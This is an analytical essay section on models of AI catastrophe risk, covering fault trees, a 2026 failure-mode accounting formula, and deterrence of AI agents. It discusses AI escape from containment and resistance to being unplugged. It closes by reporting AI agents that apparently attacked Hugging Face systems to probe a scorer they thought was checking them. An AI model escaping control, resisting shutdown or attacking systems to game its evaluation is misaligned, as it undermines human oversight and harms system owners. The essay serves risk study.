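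The multiplication rule also helps judge a popular sceptical argument. Shermer quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who concludes that the danger is improbable because five things would all have to happen before an AI became a serious problem, the last being a failure to pull the plug. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%, but if each has a 90% chance, it is about 59%. A long list of conditions doesn't make a disaster unlikely unless some of them are unlikely. The steps also affect one another, because an AI that had already made itself superintelligent would be harder to unplug.

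Safety measures can also affect several conditions. Baum and colleagues point out that strict confinement makes escape less likely but may also prevent an AI from learning what people value. If confinement lowered the chance of failed containment from 0.5 to 0.4 but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.5, the product of the two would still be 0.2, and confinement would not have reduced the risk.

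The tree does not include w. It divides goals into safe and unsafe, so spite, indifference and insufficient care all fall into the same category. It does not cover gradual loss of influence either, because Barrett and Baum assume for the sake of analysis that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself.

### The failure-mode analysis of 2026

Sienicki and Sienicki call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question and consider a wider range of dangers. Their failure-mode analysis covers how harm could begin, how it could spread, and why attempts to stop it or recover from it might fail. Besides AIs with the wrong goals, it includes organisations in which nobody takes responsibility, competitors who cut corners on safety, and people who misuse AIs that may do exactly what they are asked.

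The analysis describes a dangerous AI by its capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence, and by the weakness of the safeguards around it. It doesn't multiply these factors, because a zero for any one would then make the total risk zero, even though an AI that ran only briefly could still do lasting damage, and one without direct access to equipment could do harm through people who followed its advice. The analysis doesn't specify the functions that combine the factors, so it produces no estimate of risk.

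It does contain an exact accounting rule for permanent disasters, which include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover and a permanent loss of human influence:

Total risk = p_cat × (1 − Q) + p_other

Here p_cat is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent disaster if such a catastrophe occurs. p_other is the probability of a permanent disaster without such a catastrophe, for example because people gradually lose the ability to change how AI systems run their society.

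Suppose p_cat is 10%, Q is 80% and p_other is 3%. The total risk is then 2% + 3% = 5%. Now suppose a new safeguard prevents most of the catastrophes from which people would have recovered, so that p_cat falls to 4% and Q to 60%. The total falls slightly, to 4.6%, although a catastrophe that occurs is now more likely to be permanent. The 3% risk remains, and neither the attack-or-ignore game nor the bargaining model has a term for it.

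### What a model without aims leaves out

A description without motives can cover more kinds of harm, but it gives less guidance about how to influence an AI. Deterrence, trade and reassurance work only on an agent with aims. Barrett and Baum acknowledge this indirectly in their sixth condition. They define deterrence as convincing another agent that an action is not in its own interest, which requires the agent to have interests. Their tree includes the possibility that deterrence fails, but analysts could not use it to work out how large a threat would have to be to succeed.

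The hostility models can produce such figures, at least for idealised agents, as in the earlier examples of retaliation and trade. A government could use these figures to choose between a stronger threat, a better offer and a more believable promise.

The science writer Michael Chorost, whom Shermer quotes, considers this good news. He argues that once an AI wants anything, people can reward it, and punish it for behaving badly. Wanting something does make deterrence possible, but it doesn't guarantee that deterrence will work. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the AI ignores the threat of a fine because it expects humans to switch it off anyway, and Bostrom argues that nobody could deter a superintelligence that was already able to dominate the world.

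Sienicki and Sienicki discuss coexistence but choose not to attribute interests to AI. In their account, stable cooperation depends on people's incentives, institutions, who holds resources and authority, and whether AI behaviour is compatible with human interests. They don't specify payoffs. A regulator could use the account to check whether people can still correct or replace a system, but not to predict whether the system would accept a compromise.

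Attributing aims to a system can also be a mistake. If a faulty program keeps shutting the valves in a city's water supply, engineers need to repair it, and offering it a trade would be useless. One way to tell whether a system has aims is to change what it stands to gain and see whether its behaviour changes.

The intrusion into Hugging Face shows how each approach can lead to a different remedy. An analyst who asked only about capability, access and safeguards would recommend blocking the agents' route to outside systems and monitoring their messages. An analyst who asked what the agents were trying to achieve would notice that many of them wanted to understand a scorer that they wrongly believed was checking how they obtained their answers. Correcting that belief might have removed their main reason to attack. Blocking their access would have protected Hugging Face even if this account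 of their motives were wrong.
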